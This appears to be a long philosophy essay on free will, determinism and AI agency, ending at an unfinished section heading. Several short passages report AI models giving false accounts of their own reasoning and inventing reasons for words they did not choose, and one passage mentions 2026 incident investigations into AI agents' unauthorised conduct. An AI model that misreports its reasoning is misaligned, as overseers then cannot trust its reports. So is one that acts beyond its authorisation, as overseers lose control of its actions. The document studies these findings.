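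So engineers can run van Inwagen's replays on Anna's agent. If they reuse the same seed, it recommends the film in all 1,001 runs or in none. If they use a fresh seed each time, it recommends the film in 732 runs, give or take 14. Each seed still determines what the agent recommends, even though the varied results look like an open choice. As in List's account, both options are open only if we describe the agent without the details that determine its recommendation.

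Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and each word involves a random draw, so a single draw is also a poor model of a decision. An early draw might determine whether the agent mentions that tonight is the film's last showing. If it does, it may then recommend the film with a probability of 0.99. This process is quite similar to Mele's two-stage model but much less like Kane's, because the random numbers have nothing to do with any conflict between the agent's aims.

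### Random numbers from a quantum device

Engineers already use quantum devices to generate random numbers for cryptography, and they could connect one to Anna's agent. The probability of "film" would still be 0.73, and nobody reading the recommendations could tell the difference. But if quantum events are undetermined, the agent could now recommend the book instead, even if everything before the draw were exactly the same. It would then have an alternative in the strict sense that incompatibilists require.

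Aaronson describes a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms and asks whether it would lose its free will if someone replaced the atoms with a program that imitated them. He thinks it obviously would not. A libertarian can answer that the replacement removes the robot's alternatives even though nobody would notice. This answer is consistent, but she must then accept that the robot's freedom can depend on a difference that has no effect on how it reasons or behaves.

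The timing of the quantum events makes this commitment look stranger. Suppose the device produced and stored a million random numbers last week, and the agent now reads the next one. That number was undetermined when the device produced it, but it is now a fact about the past, so the consequence argument implies that the agent has no alternative. If the device instead produces the number when the agent reads it, the agent does have an alternative. Yet the agent has no more control over a fresh number than over a stored one, so the luck objection applies here too, in a system whose parts we can all inspect.

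A libertarian might grant free will to Anna but deny it to the machine, because its quantum device is only an attachment, whereas Anna's randomness is part of her brain. But engineers could put the quantum source on the same chip as the rest of the computation, or build thousands of small sources into the network. And on Braun's account, a neuron's randomness comes from molecules that happen to bump into its ion channels, which does not seem any more closely connected to Anna's reasons.

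Libertarians have better reasons to treat Anna and the machine differently, but they don't concern randomness. Kane can say that the machine did not form its own motives, Balaguer that it does not consciously feel torn, and O'Connor that it lacks the power of agent causation. A libertarian who relies on indeterminism alone has no principled way to distinguish the two. If anything, indeterminism gives a stronger case for the machine's freedom than for Anna's, because the machine's engineers would know that a quantum event settled the recommendation, and nobody knows this about any human choice.

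### Aaronson on copying and prediction

Aaronson thinks quantum randomness is irrelevant to freedom when its odds are known, as they are for radioactive decay. He calls a will that merely follows such odds "a sorry and pathetic 'free will'". He suggests that the important difference between people and today's computers is that a program can be copied, restored from a backup and predicted, while a person perhaps can't be.

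Aaronson says a system has Knightian freedom if no outside observer, using any technology the laws of physics allow, could learn enough to give accurate probabilities for its behaviour without destroying the system. The name comes from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks with known odds from uncertainty to which nobody can assign reliable odds. Aaronson treats Knightian freedom as necessary but not sufficient for free will. A system can have it even if observers can guess its behaviour better than chance. He once wrote a simple program that predicted which of two keys people would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time, more often than the predictions Soon and colleagues made from brain scans.

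Copying matters to Aaronson because a perfect predictor of Anna would in effect be a second Anna. If someone could scan her and run 1,000 copies, it would be unclear which of them she should expect to be, or whether deleting one would be murder. The developers of Anna's AI agent can already run thousands of copies of it on the same request and measure how often they recommend the film. Aaronson suggests that deleting one copy of a simulated mind would be like damaging property as long as others exist, but that deleting the last copy should count as murder because it would destroy something irreplaceable. He can say this without knowing whether the simulated mind is conscious.

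The no-cloning theorem might prevent anyone from copying a person exactly, but only if tiny quantum details of her brain affect what she does. These details would also have to come from a source whose odds no predictor could work out. Aaronson therefore speculates that some quantum states, which he calls freebits, have survived undisturbed since the early universe, and that nobody could ever have learned the odds they carry. A freebit might reach Anna's brain in a photon of the faint radiation left over from the early universe, and chaos in her brain might amplify its effect.

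Aaronson adds an unusual reply to the consequence argument, which assumes that nobody has a choice about the distant past. He accepts this for anything that could have left a record, such as whether a dinosaur kicked a stone, but not for the microscopic state of a photon that nothing has ever measured. He thinks we may be able to say that Anna's choice today partly explains what that state was, rather than the state explaining her choice.

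Aaronson is sceptical of this picture and offers it as a model to test. He points out that the oldest radiation we can detect dates from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, so a freebit would have had to survive the hot early universe. He also asks whether someone deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would lose her freedom until she came up. The picture would be false if physicists showed that every quantum state affecting a brain came from a source with measurable properties.

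Some people reject the idea of uncertainty without odds. They think a rational person can always assign a probability, and that "Knightian" just describes someone who has not finished the calculation. Aaronson replies that rational people can start from different assumptions and never agree on the odds. If he is right, his proposal supplies a physical reason to deny that free choices have probabilities, which Buchak's reply to van Inwagen needs. Alice's replays might then never settle at 50% or any other value. But that would not make the outcome up to her, because an outcome without odds is no more her doing than one that occurs half the time.

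Compatibilists will object that being predictable does not make a choice less free. As Aaronson himself says, a perfect predictor of Anna would have to reproduce her deliberation. Her reasons would therefore still explain both the prediction and the choice. He asks why we would still want to say she had free will if a machine could give the exact odds of everything she did. A compatibilist can answer that she still understood her options and acted on what she cared about.

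Being impossible to copy is also too easy to achieve to be sufficient for choice. If freebits exist, they presumably affect the weather and lava lamps as well as brains, and engineers could build a detector that fed them into Anna's agent. Nobody could then copy the agent exactly or calculate the odds of its next recommendation. Aaronson can accept this, since he claims only that he has found a necessary condition. But the detector would serve the same function as the quantum device, and it would not change the agent's understanding of why Anna might prefer the film.

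## The experience of choosing, and why people credit machines with free will

Nobody can return Anna's brain to an earlier state to find out whether she could have chosen the film. She may think she doesn't need the test, because both options seemed open to her while she was deciding. Many libertarians treat this sense of openness as evidence. The Scottish philosopher C. A. Campbell wrote in 1951 that he could not help believing that it was up to him which of two genuinely open possibilities he adopted. O'Connor argues that we should trust such experiences unless we have strong reasons not to, because otherwise we would have to distrust much of what we think we know.

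### What choosing feels like

Compatibilists report a different experience of choosing. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1865 that when we imagine having acted differently, we always imagine some earlier difference, such as a stronger desire or knowledge we lacked. If he is right, Anna feels able to watch the film only in the conditional sense, which determinism allows. Libertarians mean the "all-in" sense, with everything before the choice exactly the same. Nadelhoffer, Yin and Graves call this the unconditional ability to do otherwise in *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise*.

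In 2004, the philosopher Eddy Nahmias and three colleagues asked ordinary people to imagine or recall a difficult decision about which they thought "I could have chosen otherwise", and to say what they meant by it. Most picked Mill's version over the unconditional one.

Deery, Bedke and Nichols (2013), in *Phenomenal Abilities*, criticise this study for asking about past experiences rather than present ones, and about difficult decisions, where people may say "I couldn't have done otherwise" to express commitment, as Luther did. The researchers instead gave people a simple choice and asked whether it felt as if they could take either option. Those who said it did then learned what determinism is, under the name "causal completeness". For example, they were told that if we replayed the past, Barack Obama would again pick Joe Biden as his running mate. The researchers tested everyone's understanding,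 corrected mistakes and dropped anyone who got the same kind of question wrong twice. The rest rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that determinism conflicted with the experience they had reported.

| What participants reported | Number | Average agreement (4 is neutral) |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling able to steer an imagined sled left or right | 27 | 4.93 |
| Having been able to steer it the other way, looking back | 45 | 5.24 |
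| Feeling able to give an imagined 50 cents to either of two tree charities | 35 | 5.60 |
| The same with real money | 37 | 5.78 |
| Feeling able to give real money to a tree charity or a children's cancer charity | 40 | 5.85 |
| Feeling able to pick either of two buttons, one of which paid 5 cents | 41 | 5.34 |
| Not knowing which button paid | 38 | 2.66 |

The last row helps to rule out one compatibilist explanation, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's suggestion that "could have" often just expresses ignorance, as when we say that a dropped plate could have broken. Participants thought that not knowing which button paid was consistent with determinism, but that being able to pick either button was not.

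The wording of the questions weakens the other results. In the charity and button studies, participants rated whether they "couldn't really have chosen differently" if causal completeness were true. They had just learned that under causal completeness a decision has to happen, so they could agree by applying the definition, without consulting their experience. In the sled study, participants rated more directly whether there would be something mistaken about how the decision had felt, but agreement was less than a point above neutral and only 27 people answered. Deery and colleagues discuss a similar worry and correctly reply that the sled results point the same way, but those results are not very reassuring.

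Terry Horgan raises the deeper problem that what an experience presents to us may differ from what we judge about it when asked to compare it with a theory. Anna's feeling that she could pick up either the book or the remote control may not represent anything about the distant past, even if she later judges that it conflicts with determinism. Deery and colleagues answer that people's judgements are at least some evidence about their experience and may gradually shape it. They do not conclude that choices really are undetermined.

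### What people think determinism rules out

Researchers have also asked people whether free will could exist in a deterministic world. The answers have varied, partly because many participants misunderstand determinism. Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, tried to correct for this. He gave 158 people short descriptions of imaginary worlds in which a man decides to have French fries for lunch. As in van Inwagen's replays, the descriptions covered what would happen if someone turned time back to just before the decision. In the deterministic world, the man would make the same decision every time. In a probabilistic world, he would sometimes decide on salad instead.

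Across all answers, 32% said people could have free will in the deterministic world and 62% said so about the probabilistic one. But about half had taken determinism to mean that thoughts and desires have no effect on what people do, although they had read that these cause people's decisions. Others had assumed that the man could have decided differently with everything the same. When Carstensen counted only answers that showed the intended understanding, the shares rose to 42% and 91%. Only 31 people understood both worlds they read about, of whom 20 thought free will required indeterminism and seven thought it could exist either way.

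In a second experiment with 132 people, those who believed that everything is physical seemed less willing than those who believed in a separate mind to accept that free will could exist in a deterministic world. This difference disappeared once Carstensen removed the misunderstandings. He and three colleagues stated their conclusion in the title of their 2025 article, *Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism*.

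Most people who understand the question seem to lean towards incompatibilism, but 42% is a large minority. Carstensen's first experiment also had to discard about two-thirds of the answers about determinism, and the people who passed his checks may not think like everyone else. The evidence on chance is mixed too, since only 62% of those who understood the probabilistic world in the second experiment allowed free will in it. Sam Murray, commenting on the Experimental Philosophy Blog post *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (2025), reports that he and two colleagues found that participants tend to answer questions about determinism inconsistently. Some people may not have a settled view on the question.

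### Two hands on one mouse

Even if choosing does feel undetermined, the feeling could be wrong. The psychologist Daniel Wegner argued that our sense of causing our own actions is unreliable in general. On his theory, people reconstruct this sense after the fact (summarised in Feltz, Missal and Sims, *Free Will, Causality, and Neuroscience*, 2020). Wegner thought that people feel they willed an action if a fitting thought came just before it and they can see no other obvious cause.

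He and Thalia Wheatley tested this in 1999 with about 50 students. Each student sat opposite someone who was secretly working for the experimenters. Both rested their fingers on a small board attached to a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor around a picture full of small objects, stopping about every half minute. After each stop, the student rated the stop from 0 ("I allowed the stop to happen") to 100 ("I intended to make the stop"). The student also heard words through headphones. On four occasions, the helper deliberately stopped the cursor on a particular object, such as a swan, and the student heard "swan" at a carefully chosen time.

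Students gave average ratings of about 60 when the word came one or five seconds before the stop, and about 45 when it came 30 seconds before or one second after. So having a relevant thought just before the stop made people more inclined to claim it, even though someone else had made it.

This is weaker evidence of an illusion than many accounts of the experiment suggest. Students rated the forced stops at 52 on average and the other stops at 56, both close to the middle of the scale. They seem to have been unsure who had stopped the cursor, which is reasonable when two people share a mouse. The timing of the word shifted their uncertain judgement by about 15 points, which does not show that anyone had a vivid but false experience of acting.

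### When causes and effects seem closer together

People who are asked whether they felt in control may guess what the experimenter wants to hear. Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras found a less direct measure in 2002. Participants watched a clock like Libet's and pressed a key whenever they liked, and a tone followed 250 milliseconds (ms) later. They reported when they had pressed the key or heard the tone. The researchers compared these reports with the times people gave when the press or tone happened alone.

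When the tone followed the press, the press seemed to happen 15 ms later and the tone 46 ms earlier than when each occurred alone, so the 250 ms gap between them seemed to shrink to about 189 ms. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, the twitch seemed 27 ms earlier and the tone 31 ms later, so the gap seemed to grow to about 308 ms. Haggard and his colleagues called the shrinking "intentional binding", and many later researchers used it to measure people's sense of control.

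Intentional binding, the apparent shortening of the time between a voluntary action and its effect, may have little to do with intention. Marc Buehner reported in 2012 that the gap also seemed shorter when people watched a machine press a button, which suggests that seeing one event as the cause of another may be enough. In 2019, Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues used virtual reality to replay people's own button presses to them, and found about as much binding when participants only watched the virtual hand as when they acted.

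A participant who presses a key and hears a tone misjudges the time between them by about 60 ms, but she is right that she caused the tone, so binding also isn't an illusion of control. The finding is still another reason to be cautious about the times Libet's participants reported, because it shows that events after a movement can change people's judgment of when they moved.

### From some errors to all cases

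These experiments support a much more limited claim than Wegner's conclusion that conscious will is an illusion. Even if the feeling of control comes from an inference, showing that it sometimes misleads us does not show that it always does. According to Wegner, the cues for this inference are a fitting thought, good timing and no obvious rival cause. Outside the laboratory, these cues will usually occur together when the thought did help to cause the action, so someone who relied on them would be right most of the time. To show that conscious intentions never cause actions, Wegner needed evidence about ordinary actions, and for that he relied on Libet.

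But Wegner's theory weakens the libertarian appeal to experience, because none of his cues depends on whether the past left more than one option open. A student could always tell correctly whether she stopped the cursor and still have no idea whether earlier causes determined that she would.

O'Connor's comparison with perception is also less helpful than it looks. We trust our experience of a tree because, in normal conditions, we wouldn't have that experience if no tree were there. For Anna's sense of openness to support libertarianism in the same way, she would have to feel different if her brain were deterministic. Libertarians have not given a good reason to think she would.

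### Robots that flinch and apologise

People cannot directly observe what choosing is like for a machine, or whether it is like anything, so they have to judge from the outside. In 2015, Joshua Shepherd asked participants to imagine robots that look, talk and act just like humans. One of them, Sal, finds a wallet and either steals it or returns it. Participants who read that the robots feel pain and emotions tended to judge Sal free and responsible, while those who read that the robots feel nothing tended not to.

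In *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, a chapter in the book edited by Feltz and colleagues, Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall suggest that consciousness made this difference because a free agent must be able to care about what it does, and caring requires feelings. They build on Peter Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, who tied responsibility to emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. But consciousness might matter for other reasons, such as unifying the self or making information available for reasoning.

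In their first study, 324 students read about either humans or humanoid robots behaving in the same ways. One character yells and guards a hand after someone slams it in a car door, another apologises for spilling water, and a third hesitates between two cereals. Some students read that the robots learned from experience, and others read that engineers had programmed the robots with everything they needed. The students then rated statements about free will, responsibility, emotions, sensations and reasoning from 1 to 7. The free will statements covered whether the robots could do otherwise, controlled their actions and made choices that were up to them.

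Students rated the robots lower than the humans on everything, although both behaved identically. Whether the robots learned made no detectable difference. Students who thought the robots had conscious experiences also credited them with more free will, but this doesn't show which belief led to the other.

The second study therefore varied the robots' consciousness directly. Some of the 278 students in the analysis read that the robots actually feel pain, see colours and experience emotions, and others read that they only appear to. Describing the robots as conscious raised free will ratings by about 0.3 points on the seven-point scale.

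A statistical analysis suggested that this increase came from students attributing emotions to the robots. Students who credited the robots with more emotion, especially feelings such as guilt and pride, also credited them with more free will. Once the analysis accounted for emotions, describing the robots as conscious had almost no remaining effect. Crediting the robots with sensations, such as hearing music or smelling food, did not independently predict free will ratings.

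This fits the idea that free agents must care about things, but the support is tentative. The effect of consciousness on ratings of free will was only just statistically significant (p = 0.05), and consciousness had no clear effect on judgements of moral responsibility, although Shepherd had found one. The students also rated emotions and free will in the same questionnaire, so some may have rated the robots highly on everything. A better test would vary the kinds of experience separately, with one robot that enjoys music but can't feel guilt and another that feels guilt but can't hear.

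### One standard or two?

The students rated the robots and the humans differently, so people clearly do not judge by behaviour alone. This does not prove that they use a double standard, because they could require feelings of both humans and machines but take them for granted only in humans.

That explanation probably accounts for only part of the difference. Judging from the published statistics, humans scored about 1.5 standard deviations above robots on free will, whereas describing the robots as conscious raised their ratings by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the figures come from two studies with different descriptions. Students may also have doubted the descriptions. Telling them that the robots had real experiences raised their ratings of the robots' sensations by less than one point out of seven. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall suspect that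 most people already think of robots as unconscious and unfree, and a few sentences may not be enough to change that.

Determinism complicates the comparison further. Carstensen's participants mostly thought that a man whose past fixes his lunch order lacks free will. The students, however, did not object more to a robot that engineers have fully programmed than to one that learns, as we might have expected them to. A learning robot can be just as deterministic as a programmed one. To test whether people apply the same standard to humans and robots, researchers could describe a human and a robot who would each make the same choice in every replay, and another pair whose choices would vary.

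Public opinion about existing machines also seems to be sceptical. Astobiza's *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (2024) examines beliefs about the minds and autonomy of machines, and List takes these beliefs to suggest that people broadly don't credit machines with free will. But people may be changing their minds about whether machines have feelings. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States. Most granted at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences, and frequent users were more willing to do so than others. If people credit free will to whatever seems to have feelings, they may come to credit it to chatbots that sound warm or hurt, even if the way those chatbots make decisions hasn't changed.

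None of this settles whether machines have free will, but it suggests that people look for something most theories in the free will debate leave out. The students paid more attention to whether the robot would mind how things turned out than to whether it responded to reasons, which concerns many compatibilists, or whether its choice was open, which concerns libertarians.

### A machine that believes it is free

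In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), which List quotes, the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum accept that a deterministic entity in a deterministic world can't have free will "as it is typically understood". But they think it could "rightly and firmly *believe*" that it has free will.

The Blums' argument concerns a design they call the Conscious Turing Machine, in which many processors compete to broadcast information to all the others. Suppose the machine is playing chess and has several legal moves. It represents each move as an option, estimates where it would lead and picks the one that looks best. This takes time and computing power, and the machine cannot know which move it will pick until it has finished, even if its program and starting state already determine the result. The Blums define the exercise of free will as choosing between two or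 more options. The machine does choose in this sense, so its belief that it chooses is true.

How much this argument proves depends on what the machine believes. If it believes only that it has several options and doesn't yet know which it will take, its belief is true in a deterministic world. The button study by Deery and colleagues suggests that people believe more than this about themselves. Participants saw no conflict between determinism and not knowing which button they would pick, but most thought determinism conflicted with their ability to pick either one. A deterministic machine would be wrong if it believed it could have picked another move with everything exactly the same. The Blums have described a belief a machine could correctly hold, but it may not be the one that makes people think they are free.

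List adds that a person could feel free without being free. He also allows for free will without consciousness, so on his view a machine's belief in its own freedom is neither necessary nor sufficient for free will.

### When a language model says it chose

Suppose Anna asks her AI agent why it recommended the film, and it answers, "I considered both and chose the film because you seemed tired." This answer is weak evidence that the agent chose, because language models learn from a lot of text in which people explain their choices this way.

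A report is evidence only if it is more likely when it is true than when it is false. In probability theory, new evidence changes the odds of a claim according to the rule

odds afterwards = odds before × (probability of the report if the claim is true ÷ probability of the report if it is false)

Suppose Anna's agent says "I chose" 95% of the time when it has compared the options, and also 95% of the time when its developers fixed the answer in advance. The ratio of the two rates is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, so the statement doesn't change the odds that the agent compared the options. A denial is no better as evidence, because developers train models to talk about themselves in particular ways. A model may say "I am only a program and make no choices" because its training rewarded that answer.

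Researchers have found that models can give false accounts of how they reached an answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the computation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the standard school method of carrying the one.

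People make up explanations too. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the experimenter sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, many explained why they had preferred the face they had in fact rejected. So an occasional false explanation is not enough reason to dismiss what a machine says about itself, unless we also dismiss what people say about themselves. But we have a better reason to trust people in general, because a child learns to say "I chose" when she is choosing, and adults correct her mistakes, whereas a language model can learn the same words without making any choice.

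More recent experiments, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, test whether a model's reports depend on what is happening inside it. Lindsey identified the pattern of internal activity that goes with a particular concept, added it while the model was running, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model correctly reported and named the concept about one time in five. Because the concept appeared nowhere in the text, the model could not have inferred it from the conversation. Some reports therefore depend on internal states, though not reliably.

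Another of Lindsey's experiments closely resembles Wegner and Wheatley's. He inserted an irrelevant word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually said the word was an accident. But if he had also added the pattern for bread to its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as intended, and it sometimes invented a reason. Like the students with the cursor, it tended to claim an outcome that someone else had produced if a matching internal state came first. This shows that the model was checking something about its earlier states, and that the check was easy to manipulate.

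Better versions of these experiments could make a model's reports useful. Engineers could let an agent's internal comparison of two options determine its recommendation on some occasions and override it on others. If the agent could reliably tell these occasions apart, its statement that it chose would be some evidence for List's third condition, that its intentional states control what it does.

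No improvement of this kind would let us determine whether the agent could have recommended the book with everything else the same. Its reports and recommendations would follow the same pattern whether its random numbers came from a fixed rule or a quantum device. Anna is no better able to report where the noise in her own neurons comes from.

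## What AI researchers mean by agency, and what follows for responsibility

When engineers call a program an agent, they usually mean that it acts towards a goal. They do not need to know where its random numbers come from. They do not mean that it could have acted otherwise with everything else the same, as libertarians require, or that it feels anything. Several researchers have tried to define agency more exactly, and a deterministic program with no experiences could meet nearly all of their definitions.

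### Systems that perceive and act

The standard AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, describes the field as the study of agents that receive percepts from their environment and perform actions. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes the simplest version as a loop in which sensors take in information, a decision process determines the next action, and actuators carry it out, which can change what the sensors detect next. A thermostat counts as an agent under this definition because the decision process can be just a reflex.

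Russell and Norvig also give a more demanding description of agents, which List quotes, as systems that operate autonomously, last for some time, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. But a goal can be as simple as maximising a number, as in reinforcement learning, which trains programs through rewards. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), researchers usually define the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, as the one with the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less.

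This is convenient for engineers, who can use the same mathematics for a robot and a chess program. It is less useful for finding out whether something is an agent, because the engineer decides before the analysis starts which part of the system to call the agent.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is very good at stopping water, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

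Their main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. It can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the side it aimed for with a probability of only 0.75 and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse aims right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

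If it aims left, its chance is 0.30. Suppose someone then makes the floor so slippery that the mouse slides the wrong way three times out of four. Aiming right then gives it a chance of 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30, and aiming left gives it 0.70. A mouse that discovers this and starts aiming left passes the test. A clockwork mouse that always aims right fails, although it did just as well on the original floor.

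Kenton and colleagues apply the test to a thermostat by imagining that the heater starts to cool the room instead of warming it. The thermostat would still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. For most programs trained by reinforcement learning, Kenton and colleagues likewise count the training process as an agent but not the finished program. Engineers often freeze such a program once it performs well enough, and it then carries on as before even if its controls start to have different effects.

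This verdict fits today's AI agents less well. The parameters of their language models usually stay fixed while people use them, but the agents can still take in new information. If Anna tells her agent that the "cancel" button on a cinema's website now confirms the booking, the agent will probably stop using that button to cancel. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to test because we can tell them what has changed, and the same is now true of many programs with fixed parameters.

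A deterministic system can pass the test. Like the compatibilist idea of responding to reasons, the test depends on what a system would do in different circumstances, and a fixed rule can specify that behavior completely.

### A history of learning what pays off later

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about frozen programs because he thinks a system's history makes it an agent. He starts from a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske. A bird has an internal state that indicates red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state because the pellets taste good. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because learning connected the state to the behaviour. On his theory, a thermostat does not act because it has learned nothing.

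Butlin objects that Dretske's theory implies that AlexNet, a 2012 program that labels pictures, is an agent. AlexNet learned to answer "panda" when its internal activity indicated a panda, but it doesn't seem to pursue any goal. Its engineers used supervised learning, showing it a picture, comparing its answer with the correct label, and adjusting its parameters. Its answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a program receives a reward without being told the best action, and what it does affects the situation it faces next. It may have to give up points now to reach a position where it can score more.

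One common method, Q-learning, shows how a program can learn to do this. It keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each action it moves this estimate in the direction of the error

*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *R* is the reward the program has just received, *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the program has learned that taking the treasure in a certain room is worth 10 points, and *γ* is 0.9. It then opens the door to that room for the first time. Opening the door earns nothing, and the program's estimate for doing so is still zero, so the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. The estimate goes up, and the program becomes more likely to open the door because of the treasure behind it.

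For Butlin, a learner is an agent because it is sensitive in this way to what its actions make possible later. A program that stops learning after such training is still an agent, because its outputs still result from that history. If engineers use supervised learning to train a second program to copy everything the first one does, the two behave identically, but Butlin counts only the first as an agent. He also accepts that a perfect replica of a living person that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

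That last conclusion is hard to believe. The replica would walk to the fridge, and wanting food would explain this as well as it does for anyone else. Kane can say that such a replica is not responsible for its character without denying that it acts.

Butlin (2022) concludes that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. Many developers now add reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, which brings a model's training closer to what he requires for agency. Butlin (2023) argues that some reinforcement learners act for reasons, because they use a model of their environment to predict and compare outcomes. Neither argument requires the learner to be conscious.

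### Five dimensions of agency

Other researchers doubt that a single test works for such different systems. Chai and Railton suggest that even a motion-sensitive light switch has the most basic form of agency, and that a robot vacuum cleaner has somewhat more if it learns the layout of a room and starts work when it detects dust. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system's agency by its position on five scales. The table roughly compares two very different systems on these scales.

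| Dimension | What counts towards it | Bacterium | Chatbot without tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many different situations | Some | Some, at least in predicting text |
| Autonomy | Starting its own activity; relying on what it has learned | Some | Almost none, because it waits for a prompt |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help | Some | None, because someone else has to act on its text |
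| Planning | Having learned to take steps that pay off later | None | Limited, especially if it remembers nothing between conversations |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs and being able to reflect on its reasons | None | Unclear |

Dung considers some goal-directedness necessary for agency, but the other scales can vary independently. A person who can move only her eyes may score very highly on all of them except efficacy. One system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every scale and higher on at least one. The bacterium and the chatbot therefore cannot be ranked against each other overall.

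Dung leaves consciousness out of his account of agency. He argues that consciousness is so hard to study that including it would make every claim about agency equally uncertain, and that agency can explain differences between systems by itself. He acknowledges that this is a controversial assumption about intentional action. Given the laws of nature, perhaps only conscious beings can score highly on all five scales.

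### Does agency depend on the observer?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that a system is an agent only relative to a frame of reference, a set of prior decisions about how to describe it. They consider four conditions that many definitions share:

1. An agent has a boundary. We could draw the boundary of a learning program around its whole neural network, or only around the last few layers.
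2. It is the source of its actions. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that their test depends on which variables we include in the causal model.
3. It has a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
4. It adapts. A program that responds differently to different inputs seems to adapt, but we could also call it a single fixed rule that never changes.

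Abel and colleagues are right that all these choices are possible, but it doesn't follow that the choices are arbitrary, as they claim. We learn nothing new about the stuck thermostat by crediting it with a goal, whereas knowing that the mouse wants the cheese lets us predict what it will do on a new floor. List would say that the better explanation is evidence of a real difference between the mouse and the thermostat. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, but they mention explanatory power as one possible standard.

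Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, defend a much stricter standard, related to the biological criteria of Potter and Mitchell. An autonomous agent must produce or sustain itself, get its norms from what it needs to keep going, and be the source of its interaction with its surroundings. They don't think an agent has to sustain itself through metabolism. A person is also a network of habits that keeps itself going by acting, as when someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to finish a paper.

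Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models fail the conditions about self-production and norms, and partly fail the condition about being the source of the interaction. A model does not sustain itself, its developers choose what counts as an error, and it starts only when someone prompts it. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and leaves himself notes. Engineers provide similar aids when they turn a model into an AI agent by adding memory, planning, self-checking, tools and other agents to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that these additions make the system more of a source of what it does, but not that they give it goals of its own.

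Their evidence about norms is partly out of date. They say models never notice their own mistakes unless someone prompts them, but developers now train models to check their work as they go. Still, such a model checks its work against a standard its developers rewarded, and its own survival doesn't depend on meeting that standard.

### One AI agent under each definition

*Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an AI agent that works out the hidden rules of a business's record-keeping system. During a discovery stage, it edits a record and checks what else changes. If it edits the quantity on an order and the total changes too, it writes down a rule linking them, which it can later refine or drop. In the application stage, it answers questions using its rules and can no longer experiment. Its language model stays the same throughout.

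| Definition | During discovery | While answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Perceives and acts | Yes | Yes, if answering is an action |
| Would adapt if its actions had different effects | Yes | Not unless someone tells it about the change |
| Learned what pays off later | Depends on how developers trained the language model | The same |
| Dung's five dimensions | Learns for itself and changes records directly | Has the same knowledge but less efficacy |
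| Sustains itself and sets its own norms | No | No |

The program passes Kenton and colleagues' test for agency while it experiments, because it would detect if editing the quantity stopped affecting the total, and would investigate further. It may stop being an agent when the next stage begins, even though its language model's parameters have not changed. Butlin's verdict cannot change between stages, because it depends on the language model's history, which is the same in both. He probably would not count the program as an agent on the basis of the discovery stage alone. The program learns what its edits lead to, but he thinks predicting consequences is only a step towards agency unless the system also uses its predictions to choose actions that serve a goal.

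Engineers could know everything about this program and still disagree about whether it is an agent, because they disagree about which of its features matter. Someone worried about what it might do after an update should probably care most about whether it adapts, while someone asking where its goals came from should care about its training. None of the five rows depends on whether the program's choices were undetermined.

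### Explaining conduct by aims

Investigators of incidents in 2026 explained AI agents' unauthorised conduct partly by citing what the agents were trying to achieve. By Dennett's and List's standards, such explanations are evidence of intentional agency if they work better than the alternatives. But as Abel and colleagues' example of a rock illustrates, we can attribute an aim to anything after the fact. A stronger test would be to run the agent again in a situation where the same conduct no longer served the supposed aim. If the agent reliably behaved differently, the aim would help explain its original conduct.

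The agents' written reasoning can suggest which aims to test for, although it sometimes misdescribes how a model reached its answer. Even strong evidence that an agent has a particular aim would not settle the dispute about free will, because a determinist can also accept explanations based on aims, such as a detective's account of what a burglar wanted.

### From free will to responsibility

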